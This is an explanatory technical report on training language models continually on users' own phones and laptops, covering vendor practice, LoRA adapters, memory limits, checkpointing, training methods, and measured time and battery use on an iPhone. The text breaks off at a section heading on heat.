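# Continual learning for language models on users' own devices: feasibility, forgetting and user control

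## What it means for a language model to keep learning on a user's device

Recent phones have a built-in language model, a program that drafts, rewrites and summarizes text and is small enough to run on the phone's own chip. The same phone often holds years of its owner's messages and emails, but the model doesn't learn from them. Its output depends on its weights, billions of numbers that the vendor set during training and that are the same on every phone with that model. With continual learning on the device, the phone or laptop would repeatedly train the model on its owner's records, and both the records and the changed weights would stay on the machine.

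*Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann, 2026) reports that phone models "ship with identical weights to every user". Any personalization comes from records that the software finds and adds to the prompt when a request arrives. Phone systems change every year, so this description is worth comparing with what Apple and Google now publish.

### What Apple's and Google's phones do now

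Apple lists two on-device models for its 2026 software, one with 3 billion weights and one with 20 billion, of which 1 to 4 billion are active at a time. Apple says that it uses neither users' private data nor their interactions to train its foundation models. The system is personalized through retrieval, which means finding relevant past records and placing them in the prompt, with no change to the weights. When Apple (2026) announced Siri AI, the new version of its assistant, its examples included finding a hotel confirmation number in an old email and a restaurant that a friend had recommended in a message. The search index works entirely on the device. According to Apple's privacy page, dated September 2026, the system identifies the data that a generative model needs for a task and supplies it. The page does not mention training on the user.

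Two of Apple's features are harder to classify because Apple does not say how they imitate the user's writing. Siri can draft an email in the style the user normally uses with that recipient, for example short bullet points for a manager, and Apple (2026) says that suggested replies in Mail and Messages can draw on the user's "personalized writing style". Either training on the user's old emails or including a few of them in the prompt could produce this effect, so the features are not evidence that the model's weights change.

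Apple has also stopped supporting adapters, which app developers could train under iOS 26 and ship with their apps. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that works on top of the fixed model. According to Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training*, developers needed a Mac with at least 32 GB of memory or a Linux machine with graphics processors, and each adapter took up about 160 MB. The toolkit does not work with version 27 of Apple's systems. In *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a developer who asked for an update was told "we're no longer supporting adapters as of OS 27". Each adapter was trained for an app's task and shared by all of the app's users, so it was never personal. But without adapters, an outside developer who wants to train weights on an iPhone has to bring a separate model. Geyko and colleagues did this with an open model, SmolLM3-3B,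 inside an ordinary iOS app.

On Android, a system service called AICore runs Google's small model, Gemini Nano, which Google (2026) reported in April was available on over 140 million devices. According to Google's *Gemini Nano* page for developers, AICore isolates each request and keeps no record of inputs or outputs afterwards, so the service has nothing to learn from, although an app may keep its own records. Personal weights could be stored in adapters, which are the supported way to adapt AICore's model, according to *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization*, a Google paper by Augenstein, Ding and colleagues (2026). The paper presents personal adapters made on the phone as a research proposal, not an existing Android feature. By the vendors' own accounts, the description by Geyko and colleagues still holds for both systems, though Apple's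 writing-style features may be an exception.

### Weights, training steps and adapters

A weight is a number on a connection in a neural network that sets how strongly one unit influences the next. Weights start out random, and training adjusts them until the network's output is useful. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, a news article from early 2026, explains why developers then freeze them. If every conversation changed the model, malicious users could easily teach it racism, and even well-meaning users would probably make it lose some of its original training. So telling a chatbot that it did a good job doesn't change its weights.

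A single training step has three parts. In one of the tasks that Geyko and colleagues used, the record is a product review that the user once wrote, and the model has to predict the rating from 1 to 5 that went with it. In the forward pass the text runs through the network's layers and comes out as a set of probabilities for the answer. The training program compares these with the real rating and computes the loss, a number that grows as the probability of the right answer shrinks. The backward pass runs from the loss back through the layers and works out a gradient for each weight in training, meaning how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight moved slightly. Then the optimizer update shifts each of these weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In its simplest form:

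w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here w is the weight, L is the loss and η is the learning rate, which Geyko and colleagues set at 0.00001. They used the AdamW optimizer, which also stores two running values for each trained weight and uses them to adjust the size of the steps.

Fine-tuning repeats this step on a smaller set of data after a model's general training. Training on one person's history is a small job by data-centre standards. The shortest of the five rating histories that Geyko and colleagues trained on had 405 records, so three passes over it take 1,215 steps.

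Training on a phone is difficult because it needs much more memory than answering a question does. Besides the weights, the phone has to store the intermediate results of the forward pass until the backward pass has used them, plus a gradient and two optimizer values for each trained weight. Quantization stores each weight as, for example, a 4-bit integer instead of a 16-bit number, which shrinks the model to roughly a quarter of its size. A scale and an offset shared by a group of neighbouring weights convert each integer back into an approximate value. Gradient checkpointing saves memory by storing only some of the intermediate results and recomputing the rest during the backward pass, which takes extra time.

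That leaves the gradients and optimizer values, and here the usual answer is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, the commonest kind of adapter. Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices. LoRA leaves each chosen matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin ones:

W′ = W + BA

W is a d_out × d_in matrix, B is d_out × r, and A is r × d_in, where r, the rank, is small. Training changes only the r × (d_out + d_in) numbers in B and A, and leaves the d_out × d_in numbers in W fixed. If W is 2,048 × 2,048 and the rank is 16, training changes 65,536 numbers and leaves 4.2 million fixed.

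*Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) gives the size of a LoRA adapter for the whole of Qwen3-1.7B, an open-weight model (one that anybody may download and train) with 1.7 billion weights. A rank-16 adapter on every projection (the matrices that LoRA can attach to) has 17.4 million parameters, about one per cent of the base model's count. At 16-bit precision it takes up 35 MB, less than many phone videos.

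Although the file is small, each training step still runs the text forward through the whole base model and passes the gradient back through it. Geyko and colleagues point out that LoRA removes nearly all of the memory needed for gradients and optimizer values, but only about a third of the arithmetic.

### From one training run to continual learning

The runs that Geyko and colleagues measured each had a fixed history and an end, but continual learning has neither. Bell, Quarantiello and colleagues use a standard definition in *The Future of Continual Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, in which a model learns from a continuous stream of data and adapts to what is new while keeping what it learned before. Either goal is easy to meet alone. A frozen model keeps everything but adapts to nothing, while a model trained heavily on last week's messages adapts to them very well. That model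 may also lose much of what it learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

Suppose the owner of a phone changes jobs in March and starts writing to different people in a different tone. The phone could train a new adapter on the whole message history. This avoids building one update on top of another, but the computation grows every year and the phone has to keep all the old records. It could instead continue training the existing adapter on only the messages since March, which takes less computation but risks losing what the adapter learned earlier. Or it could mix a sample of old examples into the new ones, a method called replay. The phone also receives no signal that the job has changed. Much academic work on continual learning uses benchmarks that either identify the current task for the program or don't require it to be identified. Bell and colleagues warn that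 real deployments are harder because the system has to detect new tasks by itself.

The base model changes too. Chen and colleagues count at least three changes to Apple's on-device model between mid-2025 and June 2026. Each adapter is trained for one version of the base model, and if the next version has different layers and a different vocabulary, as it may, the old adapter will not load. A phone that keeps learning for five years therefore has to preserve what it has learned through several replacements of the base model.

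Not all of the learning happens on the phone. Geyko and colleagues follow earlier work in dividing the training into two stages. The model first learns the task, such as predicting a rating, through a task adapter trained on many people's data, usually on a server. It then learns how a particular user rates things through a personal adapter trained on that user's data. Only the personal stage can work with just the data on a single phone.

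### Four ways a model can adapt to its user

"A model that learns from you" can mean at least four things, and they leave the user in very different positions.

Siri AI relies on saved notes with retrieval. Anthropic's chatbot Claude works in a similar way. According to Transformer, what Claude seems to remember about a user sits in a separate database that it can consult. A new note is usable at once, without training. Because the notes are text, a person can in principle read them and delete a wrong one. Augenstein and colleagues say that longer notes slow responses, reduce quality as the prompt grows, and compete for space with the conversation itself.

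In pooled learning, a provider merges what it learns from many users into one shared model, which it can do without collecting everybody's messages. In traditional federated learning, each device computes gradients on its own data and sends only those to the provider, although Geyko and colleagues cite work showing that gradients can be enough to reconstruct the original data. Augenstein and colleagues consider this on-device computation infeasible for language models and describe a newer variant that moves it into a protected environment on a server. Even if that protection works perfectly, the provider still decides what the shared model learns, and every user receives the result. Pooled learning can therefore protect privacy well while giving the individual no say in what the model learns.

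A provider can also hold a separate set of weights for each customer. Google's Vertex AI, a platform for building commercial AI applications, lets customers tune Gemini models with LoRA. The resulting adapter serves one customer, but the base model stays with Google, and the adapter is useless without it. A chatbot company could do the same for private users by keeping one adapter per account.

Last, the user's own device can train the personal weights and keep them. The systems of Geyko and colleagues and of Chen and colleagues do this, and both are research systems. Augenstein and colleagues propose a borderline case. They train a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network, on data from many users. On the phone, it takes examples of the owner's writing and produces a personal LoRA adapter using only forward passes. The owner's records stay on the phone. But the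 hypernetwork builds each adapter by combining patterns it learned from the training population, so the adapter can't capture a habit that those patterns can't express. Whether this counts as the device learning from its owner is partly a matter of definition, but I think it gives the vendor more control over what the model can learn than ordinary local training does.

### The argument for training on the device

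The case for local learning is partly about usefulness and partly about power. Bell and colleagues worry that the cost of training has left a few large companies able to develop and update the leading models. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI whom Transformer quotes, fears a fast, personalized feedback loop that runs back to a system a company owns. He would be happy to have continual learning without misaligned corporate incentives. Local learning looks like a way to have the loop without the company, and the argument for it needs six premises:

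1. The device can afford the training. Augenstein and colleagues call gradient training of an adapter "computationally prohibitive" on a phone, while Geyko and colleagues report complete runs on an iPhone 17 Pro.
2. Repeated updates do not ruin the model. Success with one run on one history does not settle this.
3. Training adds something that notes do not. Apple itself advised developers to get what they could from prompts and outside tools before they considered an adapter.
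4. Local training gives the user control. An adapter in the owner's pocket is still millions of numbers that the owner cannot read.
5. That control reduces the risks of central learning, such as dependence on one company or a fault that reaches everybody at once.
6. Local learning does not create equal risks of its own. The computer scientist Yejin Choi, also quoted in Transformer, has warned that safety tests done before release may no longer be valid for a model that keeps learning, and here there would be a different model on every phone.

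The consequences of a false premise depend on which one it is. If training is too slow or needs more resources than today's phones have, it might still work on a laptop, or on a phone three years from now. The argument would suffer more if training added nothing to notes, because notes can also stay on the device and are far easier to inspect and erase. If local training works well but gives the device's owner no real control, the argument about power fails, though the result may still be a better and more private assistant, which is worth having.

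## Whether training fits in the memory of a phone or laptop

The first of the six premises is that the device has the resources for training, and memory is the strictest constraint. Slow training still finishes eventually, but iOS shuts down an app that exceeds its memory limit, which stops the training. Memory therefore limits which models a phone can train and how long each training example can be.

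### Where the memory goes

The number of weights determines most of the memory that training needs. The rest holds activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass.

If every number is stored at 16 bits (2 bytes), the weights of a 3-billion-weight model take 6 GB. Training all of them adds 6 GB for gradients and 12 GB for optimizer values, of which there are two per weight. The total is 24 GB before activations, twice the memory of an iPhone 17 Pro. This estimate is low because many training programs keep some of these numbers at higher precision. *MobileFineTuner* (Geng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites a rule of thumb of 16 GB per billion weights for 16-bit training, which would mean 48 GB for this model.

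LoRA removes most of the 24 GB. In *Memory-Efficient Backpropagation for Fine-Tuning LLMs on Resource-Constrained Mobile Devices* (Song and Tang, 2025), a rank-16 adapter for the 3-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 had 15 million trainable weights. Their gradients and optimizer values take 90 MB, compared with 18 GB for training all 3 billion weights. Almost all the remaining memory holds the fixed base model, which quantization can shrink. Storing each weight in 4 bits, with a 16-bit scale and a 16-bit offset for every 64 weights, takes an average of 4.5 bits per weight, or 1.7 GB for 3 billion weights.

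| Memory for a 3-billion-weight model (GB) | All weights trained, 16-bit | LoRA, 16-bit base model | LoRA, 4-bit base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model weights | 6 | 6 | 1.7 |
| Adapter weights | none | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Gradients | 6 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Optimizer values | 12 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Total before activations | 24 | 6.1 | 1.8 |

Training must also store activations, the intermediate results that each token (a word or a piece of a word) produces in every layer. The memory they take up grows with the length of the example and with the batch size, the number of examples processed at once. LoRA does little to reduce this memory, because the text still passes through the whole base model and the adapter adds some intermediate results of its own. *Activation-Efficient Fine-Tuning via Sequence-Compressed Low-Rank Subspaces* (Tenison, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) proposes LARS, an adapter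 that pools the tokens of an example before adapting them, so the adapter's own stored results no longer grow with the example's length. At 1,024 tokens, LARS used 23% less memory than LoRA on graphics processors and 48% less on ordinary processors. Most phone systems rely on gradient checkpointing instead.

### What fits on an iPhone 17 Pro

Geyko and colleagues trained SmolLM3-3B on an iPhone 17 Pro with 12 GB of memory. They stored the base model at 4 bits and used a batch size of 1. The model is a stack of 36 blocks with the same structure, and they attached rank-8 adapters to two matrices in each.

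Apple doesn't publish the memory limit for an app, so it had to be found by experiment. The largest training run that iOS didn't stop used 5.7 GB, which suggests a limit near 6 GB, half of the phone's memory. Using that much required an entitlement, a special permission that lets an app use extra memory. Without it, iOS ended the training at 750 tokens.

Without checkpointing, memory use peaked at 2.3 GB for a 32-token example and 4.7 GB for a 256-token example, so each extra token added about 10 MB. At that rate, 512 tokens would need about 7.3 GB, and iOS ended the 512-token run during its first backward pass. With a checkpoint at every block, the 32-token example peaked at 1.8 GB, which is close to the total in the table because such a short example leaves few activations. A 256-token example peaked at 2.4 GB and a 1,024-token example at 4.1 GB. Training with checkpoints ran at 77 to 85%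 of the speed without them.

A limit of 256 tokens would cut off most of the training examples in the five review histories, since 89% are longer than 512 tokens. At 1,024 tokens, 92% fit in full. Geyko and colleagues truncate the rest at 1,024, which they give as the longest length that fits in memory, although a peak of 4.1 GB seems to leave some room under the memory limit. The examples are long partly because each one includes up to four of the user's earlier reviews as context. Plain messages would be shorter. The length limit applies to each example rather than the whole history because the phone trains on one record at a time, so a longer history takes more time and battery but no more memory.

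With checkpointing, Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, trained on examples of up to 256 tokens, with memory use peaking at 5.6 GB. At 512 tokens, iOS ended the run. Only 0.3% of the examples in the histories fit within 256 tokens, so with this software, the largest model the phone can usefully train on such records has somewhere between 3 and 8 billion weights.

### Why a checkpoint at every block works best

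A training program can store a checkpoint after every block or only after every few blocks. Fewer checkpoints take less memory, but then the backward pass has to recompute several blocks at once and hold all of their activations together. If the model has L blocks and there is one checkpoint for every K blocks, Geyko and colleagues describe the peak memory with this formula:

M(K) = aL/K + bK + c

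The first term is the memory for the L/K stored checkpoints, at *a* megabytes each. The second is the memory for the activations inside one group of K blocks, at *b* megabytes per block. The constant *c* is all the remaining memory. Fitting the formula to five measured groupings at 1,024 tokens gives *a* = 8.1 MB, *b* = 282 MB and *c* = 3.61 GB. With these values, the formula reproduces each measurement to within 3 MB.

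Larger groups shrink the first term and increase the second. The sum is smallest where its derivative with respect to K is zero:

K = √(aL/b) = √(8.1 × 36 / 282) ≈ 1

An older rule for checkpointing is to group blocks in sets of √L, which would be six here. That rule assumes that a checkpoint and the inside of a block take about the same memory, but in this model the inside of a block takes 35 times as much. According to the formula, training needs 4.2 GB with one block per checkpoint, 5.4 GB with six and 6.2 GB with nine. In practice, iOS ended every run with nine or more. The larger groups that fit in memory were no faster than single blocks.

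The quantized weights and the adapter account for only about half of the constant c (3.61 GB), and the paper does not break down the rest. The model's last layer is a likely cause, because it computes a score for every token in the vocabulary at each position in the text. Song and Tang found that memory use in their own system peaked at this layer. If the same is true of SmolLM3-3B, better software for that layer could free much more memory than a smaller adapter would.

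The adapter's rank and placement make less difference to memory. Raising the rank from 8 to 32 on the same matrices added less than 70 MB. The largest adapter that Geyko and colleagues tried, with rank 64 on all seven matrices of every block, raised the peak from 4.2 to 5.6 GB. Adapting only the last few blocks saved at most 6%, because the base model's weights and the checkpoints stay in memory either way.

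How much 4-bit weights reduce memory use depends on the runtime, the software that executes the model. The backward pass reads each weight matrix in the opposite direction from the forward pass, and most runtimes pack their 4-bit weights for forward reading only. Geyko and colleagues inspected eleven runtimes in August 2026. Six had no backward pass for quantized weights, so any training they support needs weights at full precision. Two others expand each matrix to full precision whenever the backward pass reaches it. On the iPhone, that approach added 1.1 to 1.5 GB to peak memory use, which brought the 3-billion-weight model close to the limit.

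### Training in about one gigabyte

An app that holds 4 GB for hours leaves little memory for the phone's other apps, and operating systems allow background programs even less. Song and Tang aimed for less than 1 GB. Their method, MeBP (memory-efficient backpropagation), computes the same gradients as ordinary training but never holds the whole base model in memory.

The compressed weights stay in a file on the phone's flash storage. For each block in the forward pass, the program loads and decompresses the weights, computes the block's output and saves it to storage as a checkpoint. The backward pass visits the blocks in reverse order. For each one, the program reloads the weights and the checkpoint, recomputes the block's intermediate values, computes the gradient for that block's part of the adapter, and passes a gradient to the block before it. Memory therefore holds only the adapter,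 its gradients and the data needed for one block.

Song and Tang tested this on an iPhone 15 Pro Max, which has 8 GB of memory, using 256-token examples. Peak memory use for Qwen2.5 was 320 MB with 0.5 billion weights, 460 MB with 1.5 billion and 662 MB with 3 billion. The largest model, Gemma3 with 4 billion weights, reached 1,029 MB, slightly over the target. The other iPhone experiment kept the quantized base model in memory throughout, and SmolLM3-3B needed 2.4 GB with examples of the same length.

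MeBP's lower memory use comes with slower training. Expanding the weights took up 32 to 43% of the forward pass and 13 to 24% of the backward pass. Long examples also still need much more memory. The 1.5-billion-weight model needed 994 MB at 1,024 tokens, more than twice as much as at 256, and Song and Tang recommend the method for short texts such as messages and brief emails. They timed individual training steps on the phone, with ten repeats, and tested what the training achieves on a server. Their results show that a step fits in the phone's memory, but not that the phone can keep running such steps for hours.

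MeSP, a 2026 method, halves MeBP's memory use in single steps measured on an iPhone 17 Pro, according to Geyko and colleagues. MeBP derives the backward pass automatically. MeSP uses a handwritten one for layers with LoRA and recomputes small intermediate results of the adapter that the automatic version would store. For the 0.5-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5, this cuts peak memory from 361 MB to 136 MB without changing the gradients. At that size, memory is hardly an obstacle on any recent phone. But a model this small is a weak assistant, so the results for models with 3 and 4 billion weights matter more for personalization.

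### Android phones

The Android evidence covers smaller models. MobileFineTuner, Geng and colleagues' C++ training framework, handles models of up to 1 billion weights. On an iQOO 15, a phone with 16 GB of memory, they trained LoRA adapters in batches of eight examples with 128 tokens each. Qwen2.5-0.5B peaked at 2.9 GB, and Gemma3-1B at between 8.2 and 9.0 GB depending on the task. Song and Tang trained the same Gemma model in 569 MB, but with one example at a time. Part of the gap is probably because MobileFineTuner doesn't save memory by storing the weights in fewer bits.

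The framework has four such techniques. Its attention operator computes the table relating every token to every other token one row at a time, so the full table is never in memory. The framework can also use checkpointing. Gradient accumulation splits a batch into smaller parts and adds up their gradients before updating the weights. Parameter sharding moves the parts of the model that are not in use to storage, much as MeBP does.

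On two Huawei phones with 8 GB of memory, training was possible only with some or all of these techniques. A GPT-2 model with 124 million weights needed only the attention technique. Qwen2.5-0.5B also needed checkpointing, and Gemma3-270M needed all four even though it has only about half as many weights as Qwen, probably because its unusually large vocabulary makes the last layer need a lot of memory. The number of weights is therefore only a rough guide to whether a model will fit.

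Geng and colleagues also ran a three-month trial with 28 students, whose phones trained Qwen2.5-0.5B at night on records from their smartwatches. Each phone kept updating its owner's adapter as new records came in, so this was continual learning in daily use. GPT-5.5 rated the trained models' answers to health questions above those of the untrained model. The comparison did not include an untrained model with the same records in its prompt, so the gain may not depend on training.

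Tether, the company behind the digital currency of that name, also reports LoRA training on Android phones. Tether's *An Edge-First Generalized LLM LoRA Fine-Tuning Framework for Heterogeneous GPUs* (2025) describes an extension of llama.cpp, a popular program for running open models, that trains Qwen3 and Gemma3 models on the graphics processors of phones, laptops and desktops from all the major manufacturers. This is a vendor's account of its own product. Training kept crashing on a Qualcomm phone chip, and Tether's engineers found that the graphics driver had an undocumented limit of 128 MiB on the data a single operation may use. They avoided the crashes by splitting large matrix multiplications into tiles that stay under the limit. A model can thus fit in a phone's memory and still fail to train because the driver wasn't designed for such work.

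### Training without a backward pass

Zeroth-order training saves memory by leaving out the backward pass altogether. The best-known version is MeZO. It picks a random direction z, a list with one random number for each weight in training. It moves all the weights slightly in that direction and measures the loss, then moves them the opposite way and measures it again. The difference gives an estimate of the gradient:

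g = [L(w + εz) − L(w − εz)] / 2ε · z

Here w stands for all the weights being trained, and ε is a small step size. If the loss rises along z, the update moves the weights in the opposite direction. Each update takes two forward passes and no stored activations. The program doesn't have to store z, because it can regenerate the random numbers from their seed. In principle, training this way needs little more memory than answering a question.

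The method's weakness is that each step measures the slope in only one direction out of millions. Cosine similarity, which measures how closely two directions agree, is 1 when they are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular. Between a random direction and the true gradient, it is typically around 1/√d, where d is the number of weights being trained. Song and Tang's smallest adapter had 4.4 million weights, which gives about 0.0005. The MeSP paper likewise reports almost no correlation between MeZO's estimates and the true gradient. This slight agreement is enough to reduce the loss over many steps, but progress is very slow.

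Song and Tang estimate that MeZO needs 10 to 100 times as many steps as backpropagation (training with a backward pass). They compared the two methods on a server by training models of 0.5 to 4 billion weights to predict text from Wikipedia. Backpropagation improved the models substantially within the first 100 steps, while MeZO had improved them only slightly after 1,000. Even after 100,000 steps, MeZO's results were worse than backpropagation's after 1,000. Newer zeroth-order methods learned faster than MeZO on the smallest model, but their final results were also worse than backpropagation's.

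With the 3-billion-weight model on the phone, a MeZO step took 10.3 seconds, against 18.0 for MeBP. But if MeZO needs ten times as many steps, the whole run takes almost six times as long. MeZO used 554 MB of memory instead of 662 MB, and with the smallest model it saved only about 1 MB. Leaving out the backward pass, as MeZO does, doesn't guarantee low memory use. PocketLLM, an earlier Android system that used MeZO, needed 6.5 GB for a model with 1.3 billion weights.

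Some researchers still favour zeroth-order training. *On-Device Fine-Tuning via Backprop-Free Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) argues that a device with fixed memory can train a larger model this way, and that the larger model ends up more accurate if the device has enough time. This argument holds when backpropagation needs far more memory than a forward pass, but MeBP has nearly closed that gap. For the five models that Song and Tang tested, computing the exact gradient took at most 20% more memory. Zeroth-order training would need a much better estimate of the gradient to be worthwhile again. *AGZO* (2026) uses each layer's activations to choose its directions and proves that, under most conditions, the expected cosine similarity with the exact gradient is higher than MeZO's. However, MeZO's similarity is so close to zero that a value many times higher could still be low.

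### Laptops and desktop computers

Laptops and desktops have more memory than phones, but a separate graphics card can compute quickly only on data in its own memory, and many consumer cards have just 8 GB. Avinash (2025), in *Profiling LoRA/QLoRA Fine-Tuning Efficiency on Consumer GPUs*, measured LoRA training of the 1.5-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 on one of these cards, an NVIDIA RTX 4060. Training on one 512-token example at a time took 6.2 GB. Training on batches of two 2,048-token examples took 8.1 GB, practically all of the card's memory, and required an optimizer that stores its values at 8 bits and can move them to main memory when the card fills up.

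The iPhone trained a model twice that size in half the memory, but with one example of at most 1,024 tokens per step. So the graphics card's advantage here was in handling longer examples, and more of them per step. The graphics card result comes from a case study by one independent researcher, with three runs on one model, and does not establish the largest model the card could train. Avinash expects that larger models may not fit in 8 GB, even with quantization. The iPhone results, however, suggest that a 3-billion-weight model would fit if the examples were short enough and the software used memory as efficiently as the iPhone's did.

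Apple's laptops avoid the problem of separate memory because the processor and graphics unit share all of it. Geng and colleagues trained models of up to half a billion weights on a 2023 MacBook Air with 16 GB of memory, without any of the four memory-saving techniques. They tried nothing larger on it, so the test doesn't show how large a model the laptop could train.

The memory that Qwen3-8B used on the iPhone before iOS ended the run may be a better guide to the laptop's limit. With checkpointing, peak memory use rose by about 3.8 MB per token between 32 and 256 tokens. If it kept rising at that rate, an example of 1,024 tokens would need about 8.5 GB. That exceeds the iPhone's limit but should fit on a laptop with 16 GB if the user's other programs leave enough room. A real run could need more or less.

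Laptops with more memory can run far bigger models. *GreenBench* (2026), a study of energy use, reports that a MacBook Pro with 48 GB of memory can run 4-bit models with up to about 30 billion weights. The study did not measure training, which also needs memory for the activations and the adapter's values. The largest model such a laptop can train is therefore somewhat smaller, and the difference depends mostly on the length of the training examples.

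All of these limits assume that the base model stays fixed. Training every weight of a mid-sized model takes a machine with much more memory. *Towards Training Private LLMs* (Huang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) studies this on Apple's Mac Studio, a desktop computer that costs about $10,000 with 512 GB of memory. For a Qwen3 model with 9 billion weights at 32-bit precision, the paper calculates a theoretical minimum of 65 GiB with examples of 512 tokens and 215 GiB with examples of 16,384 tokens. Both figures assume a simple optimizer that stores no extra values, and both fit on a single Mac Studio. The paper's intended users are organizations with confidential data. On an ordinary laptop, continual learning will for now mean training an adapter.

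## What a training run costs in time, heat and battery

LoRA makes training fit in a phone's memory, but it saves far less time than memory. For every token, the phone still does about two thirds of the arithmetic that training the whole model would take.

### Why a small adapter doesn't make training cheap

Almost all of the arithmetic consists of multiplying by the large weight matrices. In ordinary training, each matrix W takes part in three multiplications per token. If x is the list of numbers that enters a layer, y is the list that comes out, and g stands for the gradient of the loss with respect to each, they are:

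y = Wx (the forward pass)

g_x = Wᵀg_y (the gradient for the layer's input)

g_W = g_y xᵀ (the gradient for the weights)

Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. Each line takes one multiplication per weight in the matrix, so all three require the same number. If W is fixed, the program can skip the third line, which computes g_W. It still has to run the second, because the gradient must pass back through W to reach the adapters in earlier blocks. LoRA therefore removes a third of the arithmetic. For a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix, the two remaining lines take 8.4 million multiplications per token, and a rank-16 adapter adds about 0.2 million for its own three steps.

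Gradient checkpointing cancels this reduction in arithmetic, because recomputing the intermediate results repeats the forward pass and brings the total back to three. On a phone that needs checkpointing to stay within its memory, LoRA training takes about as much arithmetic as training every weight on a machine with enough memory to do without checkpointing.

Geyko and colleagues found that a training step on a 250-token example took 3.55 seconds on the iPhone 17 Pro. All computation for the adapter, including the optimizer update, took 0.15 seconds of that, or 4%. This share rose to 7% after a fix sped up the rest of the step, so even an adapter that took no time would save no more than 7%.

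A bigger adapter can slow training. Raising the rank from 8 to 32 reduced throughput, the number of tokens trained per second, by 8 to 10%. Attaching adapters to all seven matrices of each block instead of two reduced it by 17 to 27%. Training slows more than the added arithmetic alone would slow it, because the adapters' thin matrices leave much of the graphics processor's multiplication hardware idle.

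The choice of which blocks get adapters matters more. The backward pass can stop at the earliest block that has an adapter, since nothing before it needs a gradient. With adapters on only the last 24 of the model's 36 blocks, the phone trained 34 to 45% faster, and accuracy in a server test on tagging movies fell from 48.8% to 47.6%. With adapters on only the last 18, the phone trained 67 to 77% faster, and accuracy in the server test was 47.2%. Geyko and colleagues kept adapters on all 36 blocks for their complete runs to match an earlier published recipe, so the time, heat and battery use reported below are not the lowest possible.

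### A backward pass that no one had optimized

With checkpointing, the backward pass should take twice as long as the forward pass, because it repeats the forward multiplication and adds another to compute the input gradient. On the iPhone, it initially took 3.5 to 4.2 times as long for examples of 250 tokens or more. Turning off checkpointing for shorter examples made it possible to time recomputation and the input gradients separately. Recomputation took slightly less time than a forward pass, as expected, but the input gradients took 3.4 to 3.6 times as long as a forward pass.

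The delay came from the way quantized weights are stored. Each weight is a 4-bit integer q, and 64 neighbouring weights in a row of W share a scale s and an offset β, so that w = sq + β. The forward pass works along the rows. For each group of 64 weights it computes:

Σ wx = s Σ qx + β Σ x

In the forward pass, the graphics processor adds up the 64 products in a group and applies the scale once. It can't do this in the backward pass, which works down the columns, where each weight comes from a different group with a different scale. It can instead multiply the scale by the incoming gradient once and reuse the result for all 64 weights in the group. This works equally well but requires a separate kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on the graphics processor.

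MLX, the Apple framework that Geyko and colleagues used, already contained such a kernel but never called it. The backward pass instead ran on a generic kernel that didn't use the matrix units, the circuits in the iPhone 17 Pro's graphics processor designed for these multiplications. The unused kernel also read weights and scales from the wrong places, and it read and wrote past the edges of some matrices. Nobody had noticed these bugs because no training program or test had ever run the kernel.

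Geyko and colleagues repaired the kernel, and MLX now uses it by default. The repair cut the time for a complete run on the 405-record history from 2.55 hours to 1.74, making it 1.47 times as fast, and cut energy use by a third, from 39.3 kilojoules (kJ) to 26.2. The loss followed almost the same course in both runs, so the faster run did not learn less. The backward pass now takes about twice as long as the forward pass, as expected from the arithmetic, so no further savings are available from this source in MLX.

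Of the ten other runtimes in the August 2026 audit, only ExecuTorch had an accelerated kernel of this kind, added in July. ONNX Runtime and bitsandbytes expand each weight matrix before multiplying. When Geyko and colleagues tried this approach on the iPhone, the backward pass was 12 to 44% slower than with the repaired kernel. llama.cpp expands the weights row by row on the main processor.

On Android, Geng and colleagues measured an average of 107 seconds per training step for Qwen2.5-0.5B on an iQOO phone. Each step handled eight examples of up to 128 tokens, so the phone needed at least 0.1 seconds per token. The iPhone needed about a ninth of that for a model six times as large. Different hardware explains some of the gap, but software probably explains much of it, since support for hardware accelerators is still on the framework's list of future work. Software also made a large difference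 on the iQOO phone, where the same job took 489 seconds per step when it ran in PyTorch, the standard training software on servers, inside a terminal app.

Large training jobs are impractical at these speeds. Training Gemma3-1B on MMLU, a public set of exam questions, took the Android framework 143 hours, almost six days. It used an estimated 438 kJ, about eight times the capacity of the iPhone's battery. The estimate is based on Android's table of typical power use, not a measurement of the battery. A few days of someone's messages would be a much smaller training set than MMLU.

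### Complete runs on an iPhone

The iPhone study's runs on five review histories are the best evidence of the time, heat and battery use of a long run. Each run made three passes over its history, so every token counts three times in the table.

| Records in the history | Training tokens (millions) | Time when plugged in (hours) | Result on battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 405 | 0.64 | 1.9 | Finished in 1.7 hours, using 47% of a charge |
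| 550 | 1.11 | 3.5 | Finished in 3.1 hours, using 80% of a charge |
| 500 | 1.16 | 3.6 | Not tested |
| 448 | 1.27 | 4.1 | Not tested |
| 987 | 2.35 | 7.2 | Battery empty after 3.6 hours, with 55% of the steps done |

Training time depends on the number of tokens. The 448-record history took longer than the 550-record one because its reviews were longer. A straight line fits all five runs to within 6%, at 0.0112 seconds per training token. Energy use was just as regular, at 0.04 joules per token. An app could therefore count the tokens in a user's records and tell the user beforehand how much time and battery training will take.

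The energy figures come from the phone's battery gauge, which moves in steps of 5%, so they are approximate for any single run. They exclude the 0.26 watts that the phone used anyway with its screen on. When the 550-record run started from 85% charge, the phone shut down twice, at steps 1,590 and 1,630 of 1,650. The run finished only when it started from a full charge, which is enough for about 1.3 million training tokens.

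The electricity costs almost nothing. Training on the 405-record history used 26.2 kJ, about what an electric kettle uses in ten seconds. Battery drain matters only because the owner wants to use the phone for other things, and plugging it in solves that. Training on the 987-record history, which drained a full charge, would finish overnight on a charger.

These five people were also heavy reviewers, chosen from the 100 users with the longest histories for that task. When Geyko and colleagues trained adapters for 100 users on movie tags, the median history had 36 records and the median run took 3 minutes.

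### Heat

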